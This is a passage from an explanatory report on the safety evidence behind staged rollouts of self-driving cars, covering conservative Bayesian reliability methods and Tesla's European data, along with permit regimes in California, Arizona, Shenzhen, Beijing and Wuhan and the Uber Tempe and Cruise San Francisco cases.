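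For the same driving record, the chance of a clean stage depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior is pessimistic because it gives a rate of 10 to 11 crashes per thousand miles as much weight as a rate of 0 to 1, and nobody would knowingly put a car with the higher rate on the road. Another standard prior gives each rate r a weight proportional to 1/√r, which favours low rates. The chance of a clean stage is then √(n / (n + m)). For a stage as long as all earlier driving, this is 71%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. For a stage ten times as long, it is 30% instead of 9%.

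These formulas also treat each mile as an independent trial. A thousand trips through the same junction are less informative than trips through a thousand different ones, and a fault that stops many cars at once would violate the assumption more severely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives cautious confidence figures for an assessor who doubts that successive miles are independent.

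### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can defend a complete prior, with an exact weight for every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief leads to the least favourable conclusion.

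*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example for road deaths. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% confident that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. To become 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million.

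In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief falls on a rate just above the human one, so the odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1. Driving 69 million clean miles roughly doubles them, to the required 19 to 1. An assessor who started at even odds would need about 270 million miles, almost as many as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The reduction of about 200 million miles comes from confidence the assessor had before the car drove anywhere, and the developer has to justify that confidence with other evidence.

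For staged rollout, Bishop and colleagues ask a more modest question: how likely is the fleet to get through the next stage without a mishap? A mishap here is whatever harmful event the assessor wants to predict, provided that the self-driving design causes it. The only prior belief needed is P, the probability that the design has no fault that could ever cause one. If the next stage is k times as long as all earlier driving, the calculation becomes:

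chance of no mishap = [ P + (1 − P) · x^(1+k) ] / [ P + (1 − P) · x ]

Here x is the chance that a faulty design would have completed the earlier driving without a mishap. Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of a clean next stage. That value represents a fault rare enough to have probably escaped notice so far but common enough to appear in the next stage. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, x is about 0.69, and the chance of a clean stage is at least 94%.

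The following table gives the value of P that an assessor needs for each length of stage and each level of confidence.

| Length of next stage, compared with all earlier driving | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 0.009 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 times | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

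A clean record can justify a short next stage. An assessor who initially gave the design only a 50% chance of being free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident that the next stage will be safe if it is a fifth as long as the driving so far. If it is 100 times as long, the clean record adds almost nothing, so to reach the same confidence the assessor must have been about 95% sure from the start that the design had no dangerous faults.

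A growing fleet also uses up its permitted distance faster. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles in a restricted setting such as a mine run for two years without a mishap. With P at 0.92, that record supports 95% confidence for another 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up, but if ten more join every month, it lasts about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the margin above 15 months.

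P is the weak point for learned controllers. Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory or mine, but not for a car on public roads. They suggest an approximation for the first road tests. If the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that a stage will pass without an accident, the operator could run one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. If there were no accidents, those nine cars could continue for about four more months.

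This approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres, which 3,000 cars each driving 10,000 km a month would cover in a day. The method also cannot continue after a mishap, because a single one disproves the belief that the design has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable in early testing, when a serious crash would be a strong warning. But a large fleet will eventually have mishaps even if it is acceptably safe, and they acknowledge that their method is inadequate then. The method is therefore most useful for deciding how to expand a pilot fleet, and much less useful for a service that already covers several cities.

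### When better software makes the car less safe

All of these calculations assume that the software doesn't change. Developers of learned controllers change it often, and they usually expect each version to be better. If they can show that a change did no harm, miles driven with the old version are still valid evidence about the new one, though they may understate its safety. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. They think the only way to gain confidence that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time without such a fault causing a failure.

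Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether an improved controller could make a car more dangerous. In the CARLA simulator, they paired a learned controller with a safety monitor, a separate hand-written program that detected obstacles from laser measurements and applied the brakes. They saved the controller at five points in its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor.

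The fifth version drove better than the second on its own but worse with the monitor. The difference was greatest when the researchers doubled the number of other vehicles:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often on its own but 18% more often with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the mistakes that the monitor could correct, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were too difficult for the monitor to correct. With the monitor on, the fifth version did worse than the second at all four traffic levels. An engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor with the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%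 on average.

The controllers were crude and crashed every few kilometres, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can happen, not that it is common. Because it can happen, testing the monitor once and then testing only each new controller is not enough. The same concern applies to a human safety driver, who may be good at catching an old version's mistakes but slower to notice a new version's.

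### Evidence from other places and seasons

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence an old operating record provides when conditions change but the software doesn't. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

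After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the car meets the target. Adding 1,000 earlier failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. This increase depends on the belief that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. An operator moving from summer to winter would usually have no grounds to believe that winter is no worse.

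*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate probability of failure for each kind of situation instead of a single rate per mile. In principle, an operator could then work out the risk in a new city from that city's mix of junctions, weather and traffic, provided the list of situations included whatever made the city dangerous.

Tesla's attempt to bring its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software to Europe shows how much location can matter. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page of evidence for exempting the software from some European rules, compares it with human drivers. The figures below are major collisions per million miles in 2025. The human drivers drove Teslas with features such as automatic emergency braking.

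| Road type | Software with supervision, North America | Human drivers, North America | Human drivers, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

In North America, the supervised software had 40 to 69% fewer major collisions than human drivers. But human drivers in Europe had 38 to 45% fewer than those in North America. The software's North American rate was about the same as European drivers' rate on highways and local access roads, 43% lower on arterials and 16% lower on urban collectors. These figures don't show what the software's rate would be on European roads.

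Even within North America, Tesla's fleet comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, or the complexity of the situation, as Tesla acknowledges. Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and they may prefer easier conditions. Tesla therefore describes the results on its European page as associations, not estimates of cause and effect, but on its American page it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable". The European wording is better supported, although the differences are large enough to be encouraging.

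### Tesla's tests on European roads

Tesla has also tested the software in Europe with its own trained drivers supervising. It reports 993,940 miles without a collision caused by the software's performance, though the same page elsewhere gives the distance as over 793,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, even the larger distance rules out only collision rates above about three per million miles, which is roughly five times the rate of major collisions for European Tesla drivers on the most dangerous type of road.

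At those drivers' rates, the same mix of roads would have produced about 0.25 major collisions, so an ordinary driver would have had a 78% chance of avoiding one too. Tesla's trained staff also drove 1.95 million miles by hand in Europe without a collision. Careful drivers may account for much of the software's clean record.

A second European study partly addresses the missing controls. Tesla drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome 611 times and reports results by weather and time of day. The routes have a high concentration of difficult features, and Tesla didn't train the software on them. Each encounter with a feature such as a roundabout or stop sign counted as a test, and the software failed if the safety driver had to intervene. It failed 2,267 of about 233,000 tests, or about 1%. Tesla reports no safety-critical events.

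Each drive contained hundreds of tests, so a 99% pass rate still meant nearly four failures per drive, or about one every 10 km. That failure rate may be acceptable for a supervised system, but it would be far too high for a car without a driver.

The failures were also unevenly spread. In daylight, the software failed 61 tests of keeping out of bus lanes, and 58 of those failures appear to come from one city's route, where it failed one test in five. An operator who had started in the other cities would have seen almost no bus-lane failures and had no warning of the problem in this one. Tesla states that the routes aren't meant to represent all driving, and repeating one of them a hundred times reveals little about how the software would perform in a seventh city.

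### Records, limits and the decision to expand

A company can do plenty of relevant driving and still record too little about it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre. Four failures in 50,000 decisions might be four needless interventions or four missed dangers, and a log that only counts failures doesn't distinguish them. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

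Failures to keep vehicles within a stage's limits also matter more as the fleet grows. If one mile in 10,000 falls outside the permitted conditions, a pilot of a million miles includes only 100 such miles, probably too few to reveal a problem. At the same rate, a service that drives 100 million miles will drive 10,000 of them outside those conditions.

The operator also needs a standard for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), European Union and United Nations rules both use human driving as the baseline. The EU rules tie the criteria to the system's operational design domain (ODD), while the UN regulation it examines, No. 157, doesn't refer to a specific ODD. The choice of human drivers for the baseline can decide the result. For example, on highways, Tesla's software looks 45%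 safer than American drivers but no safer than European ones.

Finally, the operator has to be willing to stop. Suppose a company promises to expand after n miles without a serious crash, and its true rate is 3/n serious crashes per mile. A single attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the company restarts the count after every crash, and its fixes make no difference, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and could then truthfully report n clean miles. To prevent this, the company has to set the rule in advance and keep earlier crashes in the count unless it has evidence that a fix worked. Permit rules that require a minimum number of test miles don't solve the problem by themselves. Regulators can also act only on evidence that reaches them, as a Cruise robotaxi's October 2023 crash in San Francisco showed.

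## Step-by-step driving permits in California, Arizona and Chinese cities

A company that plans a staged rollout can set conditions for each step, but it can also drop them when a launch date approaches. Under a permit system, a public authority decides whether the company may take each step. California and the large Chinese cities require permission at each step, but Arizona lets a company run driverless cars once it has stated in writing that they meet the legal requirements.

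### California's three steps

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in a fixed order. A company tests with a driver behind the wheel, then tests with no driver, and then applies for deployment, which covers commercial and other use beyond testing. Under rules the DMV announced on 28 April 2026, a light vehicle must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing phases, and a heavy vehicle 500,000. Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Only miles in automated mode count, so a company can't meet the threshold with miles driven in shadow mode.

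The DMV's permits cover the driving, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired transport, issues separate permits for carrying passengers. Its pilot permits allow free rides, with or without a safety driver, and its deployment permits allow fares. A company that wants to sell driverless rides therefore needs approval from both agencies. Covington, another law firm, notes that the April rules leave the CPUC's requirements unchanged.

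Permission to drive in one set of conditions doesn't extend to others. A company must obtain a permit modification before it makes any of seven specified changes, which, according to Covington, range from a different automation level to different days of operation. A modification brings further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a company expanding its driverless testing must first return to testing with a safety driver, but only for the new operational design domain (ODD).

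In August 2026 California approved Waymo for Sacramento and San Diego. Such expansions raise the question of how far a record from one city applies to another. The DMV has a written rule on this for heavy lorries, which may complete 800,000 of their 1,000,000 test miles outside California. Those miles count only if the other state's ODD is "the same or comparable". It is the same if road type, lanes, speeds, environment and traffic are identical. It is comparable if it shares enough of these features to be a reliable guide to safety in California, so the DMV must decide how much difference to allow. Miles on a Texan motorway might count for a lorry that will use Californian motorways, but perhaps not for one that will cross a foggy mountain pass.

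### What 50,000 miles can show

By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one event per 17,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once in 526,000 miles, on the figures Kalra and Paddock used. A test phase without a crash therefore cannot rule out, at that confidence level, a controller that crashes about 30 times as often as a human. One that crashed ten times as often would have a 39% chance of finishing the phase without a crash. The mileage is far too low to test fatality risk, because a controller with 100 times the human fatality rate would have a 95% chance of finishing without a death. The 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles lower the bound to one event per 167,000 miles.

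Even these bounds overstate what the test shows. The DMV's announcement sets a distance but doesn't require it to be free of crashes or system failures, which the department reviews separately. A safety driver also supervises the first phase, so the two phases don't add up to 100,000 driverless miles.

The distance works much better as a screen for common faults. A fault that appears once in 5,000 miles is almost certain to appear in 50,000, while one that appears once in 50,000 miles has a 63% chance, and one that appears once in a million has about a 5% chance. The threshold can screen out a car that is plainly unready, but the case for deployment needs other evidence.

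Much of that evidence concerns the company rather than the controller. An applicant must describe a safety case, and the DMV's reasons list five kinds of support for it: functional safety (what happens when a part fails), safety of the intended function (what happens when every part works but the system still misjudges a situation), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. By Covington's count, the safety case must address at least 14 areas. The company also has to train its remote staff, answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and keep an up-to-date plan for how police and firefighters should deal with its cars. A test phase lets the company check these arrangements while its fleet is still small.

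### What the DMV receives and what it can do

The DMV will evaluate the substance of safety cases and may bring in outside experts. However, it receives only a description of the safety case and of how the evidence supports it, because it agreed with commenters that the full evidence could be too technical and extensive to submit. Companies supply this description when they apply for a permit or when the DMV asks. The DMV dropped a proposal that companies report material changes to their safety case within 10 business days, after companies objected that nobody could tell which changes were material. If a software release undermines part of the safety argument between applications, as Waymo's August 2025 release might have done for school buses, the DMV may first learn of it from a crash or a complaint.

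The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement, including precautionary ones, after concluding that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise from the data, along with the incentive to discourage drivers from taking over early. But if the software misjudges a cyclist and the driver brakes, a company could plausibly decide that there was no malfunction to report, because every sensor and computer worked as designed. The new category is useful only if companies treat bad judgement by the software as a failure. The DMV will still learn of some of these events, since companies must also report hard braking.

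Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must find that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The rules don't define the term, so the department can weigh evidence that no formula could combine. But a company can't know in advance how good its record has to be, and outsiders can't check whether the DMV held two companies to the same standard.

California's DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather without taking away its permit. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, but the freeway order of November 2026 was narrower. In emergencies such as fires, local officials can send companies an electronic geofence, and each company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave the area. Since 1 July 2026, police officers can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company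 normally has 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury.

### Arizona's written statement

In August 2015 Arizona Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order directing state agencies to support the testing of self-driving cars. The order set no mileage threshold and created no permit like California's.

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a DMV testing permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a human was supervising. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, where Governor Ducey welcomed them. The April 2026 rules make Uber's argument harder to use in California, since the DMV can now classify a vehicle based on demonstrations, other regulators' reports and press coverage, whatever the company calls it.

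A second executive order, on 1 March 2018, covered cars with no driver. Before operating one, a company had to send the state a written statement that the car complied with federal law, could obey traffic laws, could bring itself to a safe state if its driving system failed, and met registration and insurance rules. A 2021 statute required much the same statement, plus a plan for interactions with police. Under this system of self-certification, the company judges its own evidence and doesn't need the state's agreement before the car drives.

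The main argument for Arizona's approach is that the developer knows far more about the car than any state office, and remains liable if the car hurts someone. A company can also expand as soon as its own evidence is ready. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco. Permits don't explain the whole gap, because Phoenix's wide suburban roads are also easier to drive on than San Francisco's streets.

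### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, seventeen days after the second executive order, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one safety driver on board. The NTSB published its report in November 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, losing the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber hadn't designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

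The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because the software often detected emergencies that didn't exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the danger while the human took over. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg by braking, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at 39 mph.

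If the car had braked without delay at 7 metres per second squared, from 43 mph with about 22 metres left, it would have slowed to under 20 mph before reaching her. The Volvo's factory emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving so that it wouldn't interfere with the test system. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the others.

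During the same seconds, the safety driver was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it cut this to one. It recorded video of its drivers, so managers could have caught the phone use on earlier drives, but they rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

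Uber had cut the crew to a single driver while its software depended on that driver in the emergencies it handled worst. Each decision might have looked tolerable on its own. The one-second delay was a defensible response to false alarms if the driver was alert, and using a single driver was perhaps defensible if the software could brake for a pedestrian.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona on 26 March, eight days after the crash, though Uber had already stopped its tests. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan to manage the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers, and have independent experts evaluate each application. The 2021 statute instead continued to rely on written statements from companies.

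California's mileage thresholds wouldn't have prevented this crash either, because Uber was testing with a driver, the stage at which a company starts to accumulate miles. The relevant safeguards then are tests before the car reaches the road and checks on the people who supervise it. Chongqing, in south-western China, is unusually specific about both. The rules of the city's economy and information commission, 重庆市经济和信息化委员会, require a national vehicle inspection body to certify closed-course tests and each test driver to complete at least 50 hours of training, including practice in taking over in dangerous situations. Training wouldn't necessarily have kept the Tempe driver off the phone, but a manager who reviewed the recordings might have.

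### National rules and city steps in China

In China, national ministries set the framework for road tests and cities set the specific requirements. The first national rules date from 2018. By the time the next version was drafted, more than 26 provinces and cities had written their own detailed rules and companies had driven over 2 million km of tests, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's drafting note, *《智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理规范（试行）》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. Guangzhou and Changsha already allowed tests with an empty driver's seat. The new version took effect on 1 September 2021 and added "demonstration application", in which a test vehicle carries people or goods on designated roads, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

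Chinese cities have added further steps. Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Innovative* (2022) lists four: road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation and commercial operation. Companies may already charge fares during demonstration operation. In October 2026 the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes this as a final major test before commercial approval.

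Beijing divided the removal of the safety operator into especially small steps, all within a pilot zone in the city's south-east:

| Date | Where the safety operator could be |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | In the front passenger seat, with members of the public on board |
| November 2022 | In the back seat, during tests |
| December 2022 | Outside the car, during tests |
| March 2023 | Outside the car, with members of the public on board |
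| July 2023 | Outside the car, on paid rides |

Moving the operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat changes what they can do. They can still press an emergency button but can't easily steer, so they stop correcting the car's small mistakes and the record begins to show how it drives alone. An operator in the back seat can help even less. However, only a month passed between the back seat and an empty car, too little time to learn much about rare events from a small fleet. Beijing put its system into a city regulation that took effect in April 2025. That system also moves in steps, from testing through demonstration to a pilot for wider use.

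### Shenzhen's thresholds and road grades

Shenzhen's approach is more numerical. A draft revision of its rules by the city's transport bureau, 深圳市交通运输局's *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*, sets these conditions:

| Step | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|
| Road testing with a driver | Simulations, 1,000 km on a test site and a report from a recognised test laboratory |
| Carrying people or goods with a driver | 240 hours or 1,000 km of automated driving on the roads it will use |
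| Driverless testing | 30,000 km of automated driving on roads, and driverless tests on a closed site |
| Driverless demonstration | 10,000 km of driverless testing |

On the road, the car must complete each of these distances without a traffic violation or a crash for which it was mainly to blame. This is stricter than requiring distance alone, but the distances are short. Driving 30,000 km without an event rules out only rates above one per 10,000 km, or about 6,200 miles, and driving 10,000 km without one rules out only rates above one per 3,300 km. Since violations are much more common than crashes, these records mostly show whether a car obeys traffic law. Given the choice between 240 hours and 1,000 km, few companies would choose the hours, because a car averaging 30 km/h covers 1,000 km in about 33 hours.

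The draft also caps a company's first driverless fleet at 10 vehicles for passengers or 20 for goods. The company can apply for more once its driverless vehicles have covered 1,000 km without a violation or a crash that was mainly their fault. Ten cars could cover that distance in a day by driving 100 km each. To add identical vehicles, a company must show that they match the existing ones and explain why it needs them, but it doesn't have to repeat the function tests. The city may also require more mileage or a minimum average distance between disengagements. Without such conditions, the cap would do little to slow fleet growth.

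Shenzhen's draft sorts roads into four grades by complexity, and every company starts on the simplest. It can move up a grade only after an outside organisation has screened its application, an expert panel has examined its documents and vehicles, and a joint working group of city departments has approved it. The working group can also move a company down a grade. Grading roads addresses a weakness of mileage rules, which let a company collect its miles on easy roads. But the grades may not match what is difficult for a neural network, which may handle a busy junction with clear markings better than a quiet street with faded ones.

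The draft is less precise about software changes. A company may not change hardware or software in ways that could affect the car's performance without submitting a safety explanation, and a configuration change must not amount to a major upgrade of the driving system. The draft doesn't define "major", so whether a retrained controller counts as a major upgrade depends largely on how the city interprets the word.

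The city must end a vehicle's tests if the vehicle runs a red light, drives the wrong way, or causes a death or serious injury. As written, this rule is harsher than any of the Californian rules described above, and it might give companies a reason to avoid difficult junctions.

### Wuhan and the freeze of 2026

In August 2022 Wuhan let Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service, charge for rides with no staff in the car. The permit covered five cars in a 13-square-kilometre area from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. By 2026, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), the service area was 3,000 square kilometres, about 230 times as large. The title of the city's own regulation, in force since March 2025, refers to promoting the industry.

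On 31 March 2026 more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan's streets, and the service stopped taking orders the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says national regulators then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles. This barred all companies from adding robotaxis, starting new test projects or entering more cities. Three national agencies met officials from the cities concerned and asked local governments to review their own operations. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the suspension, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

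Services that already had permits could continue, and Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were running normally in other cities. The measure stopped fleets from growing but did not reduce the number of cars on the road outside Wuhan. This is reasonable when nobody knows whether other fleets share a fault, because each added car could make the next failure larger. It also held back companies with no known connection to the outage.

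The national review ended in late June, and some cities gradually began to issue permits again, according to a later Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, which the company announced on 21 July. Shenzhen had changed its own law during the freeze, while national agencies were still reviewing whether robotaxi expansion was safe. Its legislature passed the amendments on 25 May, to take effect on 1 July, according to the city government's gazette, 深圳市人民政府 (2026). The Star reports that the amendments lowered barriers to entry and explored opening the entire city to robotaxis.

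Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars again in early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could order them in three districts, according to the news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). FintecDaily reports that the service had returned to suburban areas and avoided the busy centre. The return looks like a staged rollout, but in early September Baidu still hadn't published the cause of the outage or what it had changed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether operating in the suburbs would test the repair. A smaller and quieter service area makes crashes less likely, but it provides little evidence about a fault in the systems that connect the cars, if such a fault caused the outage.

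The freeze was also at least the second in two years. Regulators had stopped approvals for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A company can't tell from the start or end of a Chinese freeze alone whether regulators have found or solved a safety problem.

On 4 August 2026, China's industry ministry introduced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It requires simulation, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, and safety management throughout the vehicle's life (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). The standard will not apply before July 2027.

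### Evidence, checks and the cost of delay

| | California, 2026 rules | Arizona, 2021 statute | Shenzhen, draft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before driverless operation | 50,000 miles with a test driver, and a safety case | A written statement and a plan for police | 30,000 km with a clean record, and closed-site tests |
| Who judges it | DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | The company | Outside reviewers, an expert panel and city departments |
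| Ways to step back | Limits on fleet, place, speed or weather; suspension | Suspension, as with Uber | Lower road grade, suspension, termination |

How quickly driving is restricted after a problem depends on more than how strict the rules are. Arizona, which had the lightest requirements, suspended Uber within eight days of a death, but Uber had already stopped. In Wuhan the service closed within a day, while the national response took weeks and then affected everyone. California has the most precise tool because it can restrict one company in one kind of weather. The DMV's new reports on system failures, stopped vehicles and hard braking are meant to help it notice patterns and act before they cause serious harm.

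Companies object mainly to the time all this takes, and Covington advises them to allow for it when they plan operational or technical changes. The mileage requirement delays companies with small fleets the most. If each car drives 150 miles a day, a company with ten cars completes a 50,000-mile phase in about five weeks, but a start-up with two cars needs five and a half months. A rule meant to measure safety can therefore favour companies with large fleets.

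If the cars are safer than human drivers, delay also leads to deaths and injuries. Suppose a robotaxi service would replace 10 million miles of human driving during the months that a permit takes. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes over that distance. The delay would cause nine or ten extra crashes if the robotaxis crash half as often as humans, and prevent 19 if they crash twice as often. Companies and regulators usually argue as though they knew whether the robotaxis were safer, but 50,000 miles are far too few to establish that.

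A different objection, from Sidley, is that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles, despite research like Kalra and Paddock's on how little miles alone can prove. Their arithmetic is right, but the DMV doesn't treat the threshold as proof, since it also asks for a safety case. The 50,000 miles are easy to defend as a simple screen for frequent faults. It is harder to justify requiring the same number for a car confined to a few quiet streets and for one that will drive across Los Angeles at night. Shenzhen's road grades are at least an attempt to match the evidence to the difficulty of the next step.

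Others think California already allows too much expansion. The California Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, have promised legal action against the new rules, which allow heavy driverless lorries in the state for the first time. By contrast, the SELF-DRIVE Act proposed in Congress would bar states from restricting automated driving systems whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. Sidley calls the bill's prospects uncertain. If it passed, California might lose the power to require its mileage steps, and the quality of the safety case and who reads it would matter far more.

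## Cruise in San Francisco and the October 2023 crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, expanded in San Francisco in stages. It began driverless rides in September 2021. In June 2022 it started charging for them at night in part of the city, and in August 2023 it won permission to charge anywhere in the city at any hour. Less than eight weeks later, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

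### From 30 cars at night to the whole city

Cruise's first paid service had tight limits. According to *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) from the CPUC, the state commission that licenses paid rides, Cruise proposed to run up to 30 cars on selected streets from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., outside the dense downtown core and never in heavy rain or fog. The CPUC gave the top speed as 30 mph when it announced the permit. To change the hours, streets, speeds or weather limits, Cruise had to submit a new passenger safety plan. Such a plan mainly covers passengers, including how they will find the right car and call for help, rather than people in the road.

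In December 2022 Cruise applied to extend its paid service to all of San Francisco, at all hours and at up to 35 mph. By August 2023 it had about 300 cars on the streets at night and 100 by day, according to California Globe. Growth exposed some faults that the company could fix. In April 2023, for example, Cruise recalled 300 driving systems because the software could misjudge how buses and other articulated vehicles would move (*Ads software error may cause crash*, 2023).

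City officials opposed the application. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between 29 May and 31 December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. Some Cruise cars had also blocked buses, obstructed a fire engine on its way to an emergency or run over a fire hose. The city asked the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at rush hour, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed increments. Cruise replied that its limited night service had already been an incremental step.

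In *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the CPUC agreed that the stops and the interference with firefighters were hazards, but it considered the city's reports too anecdotal to change its decision. Its rules did not require a company to meet any standard of past performance. It also left the assessment of the cars' technical ability to the DMV, which had already approved an operational design domain (ODD) covering the whole city at all hours. The commission therefore checked that the passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable, and set no limit on fleet size.

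The city also argued that Cruise's cars had far more injury collisions than human drivers, based on four such collisions in an estimated 790,000 miles, or about five per million miles. American drivers have 0.77 reported injuries per million miles on Kalra and Paddock's figures, and chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the commission pointed out that a national average doesn't account for the type of road, that three of the four cars had a safety driver, and that in three cases another road user had struck the Cruise car from behind. These objections are sound, and they make the four collisions poor evidence for or against the safety of driverless cars. The commission's own figure, five collisions without injury in the paid driverless service, was too small a sample to show that the cars were safe.

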